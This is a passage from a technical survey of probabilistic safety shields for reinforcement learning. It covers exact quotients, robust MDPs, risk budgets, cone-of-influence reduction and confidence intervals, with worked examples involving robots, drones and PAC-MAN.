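$$\sum_{u:\,\alpha(u)=\xi} P(s,a)(u) \;=\; \sum_{u:\,\alpha(u)=\xi} P(s',a)(u).$$

Each sum is the total probability of the full next states that $\alpha$ merges into $\xi$. The two states may lead to different full states, as long as the totals agree. Without equal labels, a reduced state that counts as safe could include a crash. If the available actions differed, the shield might rely on an escape that the agent doesn't have, such as reversing while towing a trailer.

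Under these requirements, the risks in the reduced model are identical to the real ones. Let $\hat P$ be the reduced model's probabilities and $\hat x_h$ its minimal risk over $h$ steps. With no steps to go, $x_0(s) = \hat x_0(\alpha(s))$, because the labels agree. If the risks agree for $h-1$ steps, then

$$\mathrm{risk}_h(s,a) = \sum_{u} P(s,a)(u)\,\hat x_{h-1}(\alpha(u)) = \sum_{\xi} \hat P(\alpha(s),a)(\xi)\,\hat x_{h-1}(\xi),$$

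and the right-hand side is the risk of $a$ in the reduced model. The available actions also agree, so the lowest risk among them is the same as well. A shield with a fixed cap or a relative threshold thus makes exactly the decisions it would have made with the full model, at any horizon.

This relation between states is usually called probabilistic bisimulation. *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2023) gives the usual definition and its main consequence, which is that bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas of PCTL, a logic for statements such as "the probability of a crash within ten steps is below 5%". A smaller model can therefore replace a larger one. But the usual definition ignores the names of actions, so it would let a modeller merge a state where left is dangerous and right is safe with a state where the opposite holds. Such a merged state is useless for a shield,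 which has to block actions by name, so the third requirement compares each action only with itself.

Over-approximation resembles simulation, a relation in which one model has to match every move of the other. Bisimulation requires this matching in both directions. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) defines both relations for MDPs.

The PAC-MAN game in the experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues meets all three requirements. Its maze has 28 free cells, so the coins can be arranged in up to $2^{28}$ (about 268 million) ways for each placement of PAC-MAN and the single ghost. The reduced model leaves out the coins and has 4,624 states. Coins don't affect where PAC-MAN can go or whether the ghost has caught it. The ghost heads towards PAC-MAN with probability 0.4 and picks at random among its other moves with probability 0.6,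 however many coins are left. If the ghost sped up as the coins ran out, the third requirement would fail.

The tank model is an over-approximation but not an exact quotient. For example, it merges levels of 93.1 and 93.9 litres. If the water rises by half a litre, 93.1 becomes 93.6 and stays in the same reduced state, while 93.9 becomes 94.4 and moves up to the next. The two levels therefore have different probabilities of moving between reduced states under the same inflow. Rounding often has this effect, so if an abstraction map for tempestpy rounds distances to a grid, the resulting risks may not be exact.

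A program that has the full model can compute which states may be merged. *Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL Model Checking of Interval MDPs* (Hashemi, Hatefi and Krčál, 2014) gives algorithms that do this even when the model contains ranges of probabilities. Their running time is polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the amount of uncertain branching, which was small in the paper's case study of a large model. But people who build shields rarely have the full model, so they usually have to use what they know about the environment to justify the map, as with the ghost and the coins.

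### A robot that brakes badly under load

In a constructed example, a robot is driving towards the edge of a loading dock. It can brake or turn into a side aisle, which takes longer but carries no risk of falling. If the brakes fail, the robot falls. They work with probability 0.95 when the robot is empty and 0.70 when it is loaded. The shield allows actions with a risk of falling of at most 0.10.

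A map that drops the load would merge two states with the same labels and actions. But braking leads to a fall with probability 0.05 in one and 0.30 in the other, so the third requirement fails. The load is therefore part of the safety-relevant fragment, even though it has nothing to do with the robot's position or obstacles.

| Model | Computed risk, empty | Computed risk, loaded | Who may brake? |
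|---|---|---|---|
| includes the load | 0.05 | 0.30 | only the empty robot |
| omits the load, brakes work with 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | both (unsafe) |
| omits the load, allows 0.95 and 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | neither |

If the model contains only the empty robot's failure rate, the shield lets the loaded robot take three times the permitted risk. Averaging the empty and loaded rates doesn't solve the problem. If the robot carried a load in half of the recorded runs, the average failure rate would be 0.175. A shield with a cap of 0.20 would let the loaded robot brake even though its risk is 0.30, and a shield with a cap of 0.10 would stop the empty robot from braking even though its risk is only 0.05.

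Sometimes the shield has to leave out the load, perhaps because the robot has no scale to measure it. The last row of the table shows a sound way to do this, using what Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call a robust MDP, in which each action has a set of possible probability distributions and an imaginary opponent picks one at each step. The shield plans for the worst choice, which here is 0.30. This keeps the loaded robot safe, but the empty robot must now take the side aisle too, even though its real risk is only half of what the shield permits.

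This is sound because we can give the empty and the loaded robot the same set of two distributions. For robust MDPs, the third requirement compares these sets instead of single probabilities, so merging the two states is exact in the enlarged model. The real robot behaves as if the opponent always chose 0.95 when the robot was empty and 0.70 when it was loaded. A shield that protects against every opponent also protects against this one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a similar argument for reduced models estimated from samples, which are sound as long as the true probabilities lie within the sets.

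The opponent can also change the load from one step to the next, which no real robot can do. Suppose the robot has to brake once, with an accident probability of 0.05 if empty and 0.30 if loaded, and then cross a wet patch. On the patch, an empty robot skids with probability 0.30 and a loaded one with probability 0.05, because the extra weight gives it more grip. The total risk of an accident is $1 - 0.95 \times 0.70 = 0.335$, with or without a load. But the opponent can treat the robot as loaded when it brakes and as empty when it crosses the patch, which raises the computed risk to $1 - 0.70 \times 0.70 = 0.51$. Requiring the opponent to keep to one load would prevent this, but it makes the computation much harder. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that finding optimal policies is NP-hard in general when the choices in different states depend on each other, so no efficient method is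 known that works in all cases.

The safety game is the extreme case of this approach, since an opponent who may choose any distribution over the possible outcomes can choose the worst outcome. Whether the brakes fail 5% or 30% of the time then makes no difference. A model in which braking may or may not work is an over-approximation for both robots, so a game-based shield can safely leave out the load, but it will never let either robot rely on its brakes near the edge.

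It is tempting to merge states whose probabilities are nearly equal, but small differences can add up. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) examines states whose one-step probabilities match up to an error of $\varepsilon$. Their probabilities of reaching a given outcome within $n$ steps can differ by as much as

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n,$$

and the paper has an example that reaches this bound exactly. A robot that never slips and one that slips with probability 0.01 at each step show the same effect. After 20 steps, the risks are zero and 18%. After 100 steps, they are zero and 63%, and with no time limit the second robot is certain to slip. The bound is a worst case, and many near-equal states will differ by less. Still, an error that is negligible at a horizon of two steps may not be at a horizon of 100.

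### A budget for the whole run

The shields described so far limit the risk of each action over a set number of steps. The soundness theorem of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues covers a shield that instead limits the total probability $p$ of a violation over the whole run, however long it lasts. They developed this shield from the one in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which guarantees safety and near-optimality but requires the safety-relevant probabilities to be known.

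The shield keeps a risk budget, which starts at $p$. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also decides how much budget it will have in each possible next reduced state. It has to follow two rules:

- The budget for a state must be at least as high as the minimal risk from there, or the upper bound that the shield uses for it. For a violation, this value is 1.
- The average of the next budgets, weighted by their probabilities, must not exceed the current budget. In a robust MDP, this has to hold for the opponent's worst choice.

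In a constructed example with $p = 0.1$, a fair coin decides whether a robot's parcel is urgent. The robot then takes either a safe route, which earns nothing, or a shortcut with a 0.2 risk of an accident. The shortcut earns 10 points if the parcel is urgent and nothing if it isn't. If the model includes the coin, the agent can plan a risk budget of 0.2 for heads (urgent) and zero for tails, because the average is 0.1. It then takes the shortcut on heads and the safe route on tails. The total risk is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, exactly the limit, and the agent earns 5 points on average.

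By the soundness theorem, every policy that the shield allows has a total risk of at most $p$ in the full environment if two conditions hold. The reduced model must be an exact quotient, and the upper bound on the minimal risk at the start must be no higher than $p$. If that bound is higher, the shield has no risk budget.

The proof rests on a simple observation about averages. Let $Y_t$ be the budget after $t$ steps, and let it stay at 1 once a violation has occurred. The second rule prevents the expected budget from rising, so

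$$\Pr(\text{violation within } t \text{ steps}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[Y_t] \;\le\; Y_0 = p.$$

The first inequality holds because every run with a violation contributes a budget of 1 to the average. The bound is the same for every $t$, so it also holds for the whole run.

The exact quotient matters because the shield calculates the average with the reduced model's probabilities. If these are wrong, the real expected budget can rise. Suppose the loaded robot reaches the edge of the dock with a budget of 0.05, and the model contains only the empty robot's brakes. The shield allows braking because the model's 5% chance of a fall equals the budget. But the real expected budget rises to 0.30, so the second inequality fails.

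The theorem also guarantees that the agent always has a permitted choice. The first rule keeps the budget at or above the bound on the minimal risk from the current state, so the agent can at least switch to the safest behaviour.

### What it can cost to leave out chance

The coin in the parcel example affects only the reward. Heads and tails have the same labels and actions, and the shortcut carries a risk of 0.2 in both cases, so merging them gives an exact quotient and the shield remains sound. However, the shield now forbids the policy that was allowed before.

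Without the coin, the reduced model has only one state after the toss, with a budget of 0.1. Always taking the shortcut from that state would need a budget of 0.2, so the shield doesn't let the agent commit to the shortcut, even on heads. An agent that took the shortcut only on heads would have a total risk of just 0.1, but the reduced model has no information to distinguish it from an agent that always takes the shortcut, whose total risk is 0.2.

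The agent doesn't lose everything, because the shield restricts the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. Taking the shortcut with probability 0.5 needs a budget of only $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, so the shield allows it. The best the agent can do is to toss a coin of its own when the parcel is urgent and take the safe route when it isn't. It then earns 2.5 points on average instead of 5, and its total risk is 0.05, half of what the limit permits. Leaving out the coin has cost it half the reward and made nothing unsafe. (A shield with a fixed cap of 0.1 on each action would forbid the shortcut even with the coin in the model. The loss from hiding the coin arises only with shields that can spread risk unevenly over different outcomes.)

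Hamel-De le Court and colleagues rule out such losses by requiring, in their optimality theorem, that each history of reduced states and actions be compatible with only one history of full states. They call an environment with this property conditionally deterministic with respect to the map. The parcel example does not meet this condition, because the same reduced history can follow from heads or tails. Without the condition, they explain, a safe policy may behave differently in full states that share a reduced history, and certifying the policy may then be impossible without knowing more about the full environment.

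When the condition holds and the shield uses the exact minimal risks, the agent loses nothing. For every safe policy in the full environment, the shield allows one with at least the same expected return. In practice, a computer may find only upper bounds on the minimal risks. Let $e$ be the largest error of these bounds in any state, and let $b$ be the bound at the start, which must be below $p$. If the total reward always lies between $-B$ and $B$, the loss in expected return is at most

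$$2B\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{e}{e + p - b}.$$

For example, if $p = 0.1$, $b = 0.05$ and $e = 0.001$, then $\varepsilon$ is about 0.02. If the total reward lies between −10 and 10, the shield reduces the agent's total reward by at most about 0.4 points. The guarantee weakens as $b$ approaches $p$, which happens when even the safest behaviour uses up most of the permitted risk. If rewards are discounted and are at most $Z$ per step in absolute value, the bound is $2Z\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

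The coins in PAC-MAN satisfy the extra condition. Their starting arrangement is fixed, and PAC-MAN's path determines which are left, so leaving them out of the model reduces neither safety nor reward. The same is true of the warehouse parcels from the previous section if they are all there at the start. If new parcels appeared at random, the robots' positions would no longer determine which parcels were waiting. The shield would still be sound, but the optimality theorem would not apply.

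Another of the paper's experiments has randomness of this kind. An agent keeps a media stream running by filling a buffer at a slow or a fast rate, and it loses a point whenever the buffer is empty. A separate danger level tends to rise when the agent fills the buffer at the fast rate and to fall slightly at the slow rate. The probability that the danger level exceeds 20 during the run must be at most 0.5. The danger level depends on the agent's choices and on chance but not on the buffer, so the shield's model leaves the buffer out. This reduces the number of states from 44,440 to 2,222.

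This is an exact quotient, so the soundness theorem applies. But data packets enter and leave the buffer at random, so how full it is can't be inferred from the history of danger levels and actions, and the optimality theorem therefore doesn't apply. There may be no loss, as there would be none in the parcel example if the shortcut earned 10 points on tails too. But the shield might forbid a policy that takes risks only in runs where the buffer is nearly empty, even if that policy is safe overall.

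## How is the safety-relevant part chosen?

The exact-quotient condition can confirm that a reduced model is good enough, but it gives no procedure for finding one. In most shielding papers, the researchers decide which variables matter. Alshiekh and colleagues did this for Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine and picks up divers. Their agent learned only from screen images, while their shield used three numbers from the game's simulator: the submarine's depth, its remaining oxygen and the number of divers on board. The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and it could not surface without divers while it still had enough oxygen. The shielded agent never broke either rule and scored as well as an unshielded one.

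Three numbers were enough because the two rules depend on nothing else. The shield's model doesn't contain the objects the submarine has to avoid, so the shield doesn't protect the submarine from them.

The choice was less obvious for another shield in the same paper, where the agent drove a simulated car around a block. The shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees, so its tightest circle had a radius of about 23 pixels. A warning at 60 pixels therefore left enough room to turn away, and the shielded car never crashed. With a warning at 20 pixels, the shield would have reacted too late to stop a car heading straight for a wall from hitting it.

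For the delivery drone, Könighofer and colleagues suggest leaving the temperature and the destination out of the model. That seems reasonable, but a variable can also affect safety through other variables, and these indirect effects are easy to miss when someone chooses the variables by hand.

### Following the dependencies backwards

People who verify computer chips have a mechanical method for finding these chains, called cone-of-influence reduction. It starts with the variables in the safety property, adds every variable that their next values depend on, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add:

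$$C_0 = \{\text{variables in the property}\}, \qquad C_{k+1} = C_k \cup \{\, y : \text{the next value of some } x \in C_k \text{ depends on } y \,\}.$$

The final set is called the cone of influence, and the model can omit everything outside it. Biere, Clarke and colleagues (1999), in *Verifying Safety Properties of a PowerPC Microprocessor Using Symbolic Model Checking*, say that several people seem to have discovered the method independently.

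The safety-relevant part includes only the variables that affect the property, directly or through other variables. Kofroň's lecture slides, *Abstractions and Symmetries*, give the example of a system with three bits. The first flips at every step, the second depends on itself and the first, and the third depends on all three. Checking a property of the third bit therefore requires the whole system, while checking a property of the first requires only that bit, even though the other two depend on it.

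Biere and colleagues applied the method to 20 safety properties of five control circuits from a PowerPC processor. They measured a circuit's size by its latches, which store one bit each, so removing a latch halves the number of conceivable states. In one circuit, the reduction left 77 of 371 latches. In another with 265 latches, it left 113 for two properties but only 23 for a third. The relevant part of a system depends heavily on the property, so a shield for a new property may need a different part of the same environment.

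The method also works for factored MDPs, whose states consist of separate variables. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013) describes each action's effects with a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from variables at one step to the variables they influence at the next. Planning researchers usually follow the arrows back from the reward. *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes* (2013), for example, removes variables that have no "causal chain" to the reward. To build a shield, one follows the arrows back from the safety property instead, and includes the arrows for every action because the agent might take any of them.

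If the set also contains the variables that determine which actions are available, the result is an exact quotient. For models without probabilities, *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) likewise lists the cone of influence among bisimulation-based abstractions.

### A drone with seven variables

In a constructed example, a delivery drone must not hit a building or another drone. The buildings don't move, so the safety property involves only the positions of the two drones. The table shows what each variable's next value depends on, apart from the agent's action.

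| Variable | Possible values | Next value depends on |
|---|---|---|
| position | 100 | position, wind |
| other drone's position | 100 | other drone's position, position, wind |
| wind | 3 | wind |
| battery | 10 | battery, load, temperature |
| load | 2 | load, position, destination |
| temperature | 5 | temperature |
| destination | 20 | destination |

The first round adds the wind, and the second round adds nothing. The fragment therefore has $100 \times 100 \times 3 = 30{,}000$ states, compared with 60 million for all seven variables. It leaves out the temperature and the destination, as Könighofer and colleagues suggest.

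Now suppose the drone's motors weaken when the battery is low, so the wind can push the drone further. This adds one arrow, from the battery to the position. The first round now adds the wind and the battery. The second adds the load and the temperature, because a heavy parcel and cold weather both drain the battery faster. The third adds the destination, because the drone becomes lighter when it drops off its parcel there. The fragment now contains all seven variables, so it is no smaller than the full model.

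Chitnis, Silver and colleagues (2020), in *CAMPs*, point out that most variables can affect the reward under some sequence of actions, so removing only the irrelevant ones often saves little. The same is probably true of safety.

One remedy is an over-approximation in which the battery can drain at any rate between the slowest and the fastest possible, whatever the load and temperature. The battery's next level then depends only on its current level, so the load, temperature and destination can be left out again. This leaves 300,000 states but makes the shield more cautious.

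Chitnis and colleagues restrict the agent's behavior instead. For example, a household robot that stays indoors can ignore the weather. Their planning program adds such a restriction, drops the variables that no longer matter, and plans in the smaller model. Similarly, if the other drone never crosses a certain river, a shield could keep the agent on the opposite bank and leave the other drone out of the model. The shield would then have to enforce that restriction as a safety property too.

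A riskier option is to ignore weak influences. In *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*, Dearden and Boutilier describe a method that keeps everything that influences a relevant fact, and a looser version that ignores effects with little influence, such as very improbable ones. They bound the resulting error but note that tight, predictable bounds are difficult to obtain. Their bounds are on lost reward, whereas a shield's error would be in the computed risk, where small errors can add up over many steps.

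### Why rewards and goals usually drop out

The safety-relevant part excludes the reward because no variable's next value depends on it. The destination is less straightforward because it influences the drone's actions, which influence its position. For example, a drone with a parcel for the north of the city will fly north.

The shield's model still omits the destination because it doesn't predict what the agent will do. The shield checks every action the agent could take in every state, so the agent's reasons for choosing one don't matter. The model omits rewards for the same reason, even though they shape the whole policy.

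This argument doesn't apply to the other drone, because the shield can't veto that drone's moves. The shield's model has to either predict those moves or allow for all of them. If the other drone is also making a delivery, its destination affects where it goes next, so a model that predicts its moves should include the destination. A model that allows for every possible move can leave the destination out.

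The agent's own destination becomes relevant when the safety property involves it, as the 30-minute deadline does. Könighofer and colleagues also suggest that a shield could keep a drone from running out of battery before it arrives. The next table applies the method to these properties, using the original arrows without the weakening motors. The clock counts whole minutes from 0 to 30.

| Property | Starting variables | Added | States |
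|---|---|---|---|
| no collision | both positions | wind | 30,000 |
| arrival within 30 minutes | position, destination, clock | wind | 186,000 |
| battery lasts until arrival | position, destination, battery | wind, load, temperature | 600,000 |

The model for the battery property must include the temperature again but can leave out the other drone. A single shield for both the collision rule and the deadline would need 18.6 million states. Two separate shields would be much smaller, but together they could leave the agent with no permitted action, for instance if the only route that meets the deadline leads past the other drone.

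### Where the arrows come from

A chip's design already includes the dependency graph, since the circuit description lists which signals feed into each latch. For a warehouse robot, someone has to work out the graph, and this is the main difficulty with the method. A safety-only model is meant to let the task dynamics remain unknown, but leaving the robot's load out of the model requires knowing that the load never affects the brakes, for any action in any state.

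Such knowledge is easier to get than a full model, as with the water tank's heater. But an engineer who leaves out an arrow is assuming that one variable does not directly affect another, and the method cannot check that assumption. If the engineer forgets the arrow from the load to the brakes, the procedure will return a fragment without the load.

In *Dynamic probabilistic logic models for effective abstractions in RL* (2021), experts write down which facts influence which others at the next step, so other people can at least check these claims. A program then collects everything that can affect the reward. The reduced model preserves the best achievable reward if the experts' claims hold in the environment.

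A program can also estimate the arrows from data. Chitnis and colleagues assume access to a simulator, which their program uses to vary the first variable in each pair and test whether the distribution of the second changes at the next step, with the remaining variables held at sampled values. A neural network then learns which restriction on behavior to impose in each new task. In tests that included robots moving among obstacles and handling objects, the method consistently achieved a better trade-off between reward and computing time than the alternatives.

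Finding every independence could in theory take arbitrarily many samples. For a shield, rare dependencies are the main concern. Suppose a drone's motors respond to the load only in severe frost, which occurs in 1% of the samples. The chance that 100 independent samples contain no frost is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, and the program would find no arrow from the load to the position. An extra arrow only makes the model larger, but a missing one can make the shield unsafe, so a program that selects variables for a shield should keep any variable whose relevance is uncertain.

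Methods designed for rewards can also discard what a shield needs. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) presents a program that learns a dependency graph from data, keeps the variables that the agent can influence and those that affect them, and drops the rest. The paper states that this doesn't cover tasks that involve the dropped variables and assumes that such tasks are relatively uncommon.

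In collision avoidance, safety usually depends on objects that the agent can't influence. For example, a second drone might fly a fixed route and ignore the agent. It doesn't affect the agent's position until the two collide. If the training data contain no collisions, the learned graph may have no arrow between the drones, and the program would drop the second drone as irrelevant. Starting from the safety property avoids this mistake, because "no collision" is defined by both drones' positions.

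### What can matter within the horizon

A shield that looks only a few steps ahead can also ignore values that can't affect the property within those steps. Biere and colleagues call this the bounded cone of influence. In their example, five variables form a chain in which each takes the value that the one before it had a step earlier, and the property concerns the fourth. The ordinary method removes only the fifth variable. But the fourth variable's value at step 3 depends only on the third at step 2, the second at step 1 and the first at the start, so a check of step 3 can ignore all other values.

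For the drone with weakening motors, the destination affects the load after one step, the battery after two and the position after three. A shield with a two-step horizon could therefore leave out the destination, but it would still need the load and the temperature.

The benefit fades quickly as the horizon grows. In the PowerPC circuits, the bounded method produced formulas with on average 31% fewer clauses (the elementary conditions in a formula) than the ordinary method at two steps, but only 4% fewer at 20 steps. The absolute saving stayed at about 4,900 clauses from five steps onwards, by which point nearly everything that could influence the property had done so.

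Physical distance is more useful because vehicles need time to travel, which is why Jansen and colleagues can ignore distant adversaries. If the agent and another robot each move at most one crossing per round, the distance between them shrinks by at most two per round. Within a horizon of five rounds, a robot that starts more than ten crossings away cannot collide with the agent. Leaving that robot out changes none of the computed risks if it can affect the agent only by colliding with it.

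That condition can fail when robots react to each other. A robot 12 crossings away might make a nearer one swerve into the agent's path. Jansen and colleagues rule this out in their behavior models by assuming that each adversary reacts only to the agent. Software has a similar problem. Telbisz, Bajczi and colleagues note that a program with concurrent threads may use a statement's result under one order of execution but not under another. A variable's relevance can therefore depend on what happens during the run, which a single graph drawn in advance doesn't show.

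An arrow may also be removed if the agent cannot reach the states where it has an effect. Suppose the drone takes off with its battery at level 10, loses at most one level every five minutes, and its motors weaken only below level 3. On a 30-minute flight, the battery never falls below level 4, so the arrow from the battery to the position has no effect. The battery, load, temperature and destination all drop out of the model, which is back to 30,000 states. But the shield is valid only for flights that start with a full battery and last no more than 30 minutes.

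*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey, reports that the two kinds of reduction work much better together than separately. In one manufacturing example, removing unreachable states and then irrelevant variables left models ranging from 256 states down to effectively none. When no states remain, nothing the agent can do affects the reward. For a shield, the equivalent would be a situation in which every action carries the same risk.

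### Shielding only the busiest crossings

Designers can also limit a shield to certain places. Jansen and colleagues tested this in a simulated warehouse where forklifts collect packages from shelves and take them to an exit. Some corridors may be too narrow for two forklifts to pass, and the area near the exit is the most crowded because every forklift has to go there. The agent earned 20 points for loading each package and 20 for delivering it, and lost one point per step. It earned 500 points for delivering everything and lost 500 for a collision, and either event ended the episode.

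The shield covered only the crossings closest to the exit, and the experiment varied how many. These are averages over training.

| Crossings shielded | Score | Share of episodes completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 0.16 |
| 2 | −27.6 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 420 | 0.71 |

Shielding the first two crossings raised the completion rate by 15 percentage points, and shielding the next six added another 40, so each crossing contributed about seven points on average. With eight crossings shielded, about 29% of episodes still ended in a collision. Covering more crossings had very little further effect, so the uncovered crossings can't explain most of these collisions. More likely causes are the risks the shield tolerates, its ten-step horizon and errors in the behavior models.

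This method reduces the number of decisions to analyse, but each analysis still needs the same variables. It is also better suited to shields that limit risk than to shields that guarantee absolute safety. If a game-based shield skips some crossings, a single bad choice there can take the agent out of the winning region, unless every action at those crossings is known to be safe.

### Modelling only the immediate danger

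*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) leaves the most out of the model. Its shield models only the probability $P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ is safe in state $s$, so it doesn't have to predict the next state. The user writes a few logical rules about danger, and neural networks estimate from images or sensor data whether the rules' conditions hold.

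In the paper's driving example, a network estimates that there is an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8. One rule states that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$. The shield doesn't compare this number with a threshold. It makes safer actions more likely and riskier ones less likely:

$$\pi^{+}(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}\;\pi(a \mid s).$$

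Suppose the agent would accelerate or brake with probability 0.5 each, and that braking is always safe while accelerating is safe with probability 0.28. The agent's probability of staying safe is then 0.64. The shield lowers the probability of accelerating to $0.14/0.64$, or about 0.22, which raises the probability of staying safe to 0.84. According to the model, the shielded policy is never less safe than the original. But the agent can still take a dangerous action unless that action's probability of being safe is zero.

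This kind of shield needs only local information. In a version of PAC-MAN, Yang and colleagues used four sensors to detect ghosts in the neighbouring cells. They also tested rules that cover several steps ahead, which require sensors for every cell within that distance. The circuit in the table is the compiled form of the rules, and the returns and violations are normalised.

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Evaluation time (s) | Return | Violations |
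|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | – | – |

Looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced violations by about 30% and slightly increased the return. But at four steps, evaluating the rules took almost half a minute. One-step rules take little computation because they don't account for how danger develops, and much of the computation they avoid becomes necessary once the rules have to cover several steps.

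In a car-racing game, the sensors showed where the grass beside the track was but not the car's speed or the friction of the road, so the shield couldn't account for the car's inertia. A conventional shield that used these sensors to reject actions led to 18% more violations than no shield, even when the sensors made no errors. The probabilistic logic shield halved the violations, but its agent also learned from a penalty for unsafe policies, which in this game improved safety more than correcting the actions did. Following the dependencies backwards would have revealed that speed was missing, because a car's next position depends on it.

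## Where do the dynamics inside the fragment come from?

After choosing the fragment's variables, the designer still has to specify how they change. For example, a fragment that includes a racing car's speed also needs a model of how quickly the car slows down on grass. Jansen and colleagues modelled their ghosts by counting moves in small arenas, which gives one probability per move but no estimate of its error. The designer could instead plan for the worst possible behaviour, put error margins around the counts, or build the model from the agent's own experience.

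### Assuming the worst

The approach that needs the least information is to list the moves an adversary could make and assume that it always picks the most harmful one. Könighofer and colleagues note that this is useful when there isn't enough data to derive probabilities. They use it in an experiment where the agent flies a delivery drone over a grid with buildings and, in the shield's model, a second drone is trying to hit it. The agent earns a reward for reaching the target and receives a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every step. The shielded agent never collided.

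After about 120,000 training steps, averaged over five runs, the unshielded agent reached a reward similar to the shielded agent's, but it had accumulated collisions, plotted on a chart whose scale runs to 1,500. The shielded agent learned much faster because the shield handled the hard part of this task, which was avoiding the second drone. The gain would probably be smaller in a task that was difficult for other reasons.

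The guarantee covers any behaviour of the second drone that uses only the listed moves, so it would fail if the drone could cross two cells in one step and the list didn't include that move. The drawback, as usual with safety games, is that the shield assumes the worst case. It treats a sensor that might fail as one that always fails at the worst moment, which the review calls too pessimistic to be useful.

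A model can also be pessimistic about one thing and probabilistic about another. In a stochastic game, some states belong to the agent and others to the adversary, and every move can still have a random outcome. The risk is then

$$x_h(s) = \begin{cases} \min_a \mathrm{risk}_h(s,a) & \text{if it is the agent's turn,} \\ \max_b \mathrm{risk}_h(s,b) & \text{if it is the adversary's turn.} \end{cases}$$

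Such a model can keep the measured probabilities for a slippery floor while the shield assumes the worst about another robot on it. Pranger and Könighofer added algorithms to TEMPEST that compute these risks soundly. Previously, TEMPEST could do this only for MDPs. The patrolling adversary in their test followed a fixed route, so the shield guarded against attacks that never came. The map evidently had enough room for this caution, but in a narrow corridor the same worst-case assumption could have left the agent with no way through.

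### From counts to intervals

With data, a shield can be less pessimistic. In the constructed warehouse, the other robot went to crossing d in 24 of 40 observations, which gives an estimate of 0.6, but the true probability could easily be 0.5 or 0.7. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore replace each estimate with a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions. Let $\tau$ be the accepted chance that the interval misses the true value. If the true probability were at the lower end of the interval, the chance of a count of 24 or more would be $\tau/2$. If it were at the upper end, the chance of a count of 24 or fewer would be $\tau/2$. For $\tau = 0.05$, the interval runs from 0.43 to 0.75.

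In general, if $k$ of $n$ samples of an action in some state led to a particular next state, the two ends are

$$\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{\tau}{2};\, k,\, n-k+1\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{\tau}{2};\, k+1,\, n-k\right),$$

where $\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(q; a, b)$ is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ has probability $q$. The lower end is 0 if $k = 0$, and the upper end is 1 if $k = n$. The result is a robust MDP whose sets contain all probabilities that lie within the intervals and add up to one.

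A single wrong interval could make the shield unsafe, so the method has to account for all of them together. With $\psi$ transitions, the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most $\psi\tau$. Setting $\tau = 0.05/\psi$ therefore gives 95% confidence in the whole model. For a grid with 225 states and five actions, where any state might follow any other, $\psi$ is $225^2 \times 5 = 253{,}125$, and $\tau$ is about two in ten million.

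This costs less than one might expect. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler margin on either side of the estimate,

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2n}},$$

and lowering $\tau$ from 0.05 to two in ten million only about doubles it. Getting back to the original margin takes a little over four times as many samples.

The 95% refers to the random sampling of the data. For up to 5% of datasets sampled this way, at least one interval is wrong, and the soundness theorem then gives no guarantee.

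If the reduced model is an exact quotient, the omitted features don't affect the probabilities that the shield needs, so the samples can come from a simulator without those features. For example, a simulator of Pacman and the ghost without any coins produces equally valid data. However, the simulator must allow the user to start from any reduced state and try any action, as often as necessary. For the grid with 225 states, taking 20,000 samples of each action in each state requires 22.5 million samples in total.

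### Transitions that never show up

A transition that never appears in the samples may still be possible. After 1,000 samples without it, the interval for $\tau = 0.05$ has an upper bound of $1 - 0.025^{1/1000}$, or about 0.0037. If the model contained only such intervals, the opponent could move the agent from anywhere on the map straight into the lava with this probability at every step. The risk would be 31% over 100 steps, and over an unlimited run the agent would be certain to end up in the lava. More samples lower the per-step probability but never bring it to zero.

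Hamel-De le Court and colleagues consider two solutions. In the first, someone supplies the graph of the model, which lists the transitions that can occur but not their probabilities. For example, if a ghost moves one cell at a time, the graph leaves out jumps across the maze. Any transition missing from the graph gets probability zero.

The second way is to assume a minimum probability $p_{\min}$ for every possible transition. Suppose $p_{\min} = 0.1$, and an action has led to two states whose probability intervals have lower ends of 0.65 and 0.28. These add up to 0.93, which leaves at most 0.07 for unseen transitions. A third transition would need a probability of at least 0.1, so there isn't one, up to the accepted chance of error. If the sum were below 0.9, the shield would need more samples.

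Both assumptions come from outside the data, and more data can't correct them if they are wrong. With a known graph and no samples, every interval runs from 0 to 1, and the robust model is as pessimistic as the worst-case game. Each sample then moves the model a little closer to the true MDP.

### How the intervals did in tests

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields in three environments, with two versions of each. The agent manages a media stream, crosses a 15 × 15 grid with bombs and coloured goals, or collects coins in a Pacman maze.

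| Environment | Safety property | Required probability |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | at most 50 fast fills in 100 steps | 0.5 |
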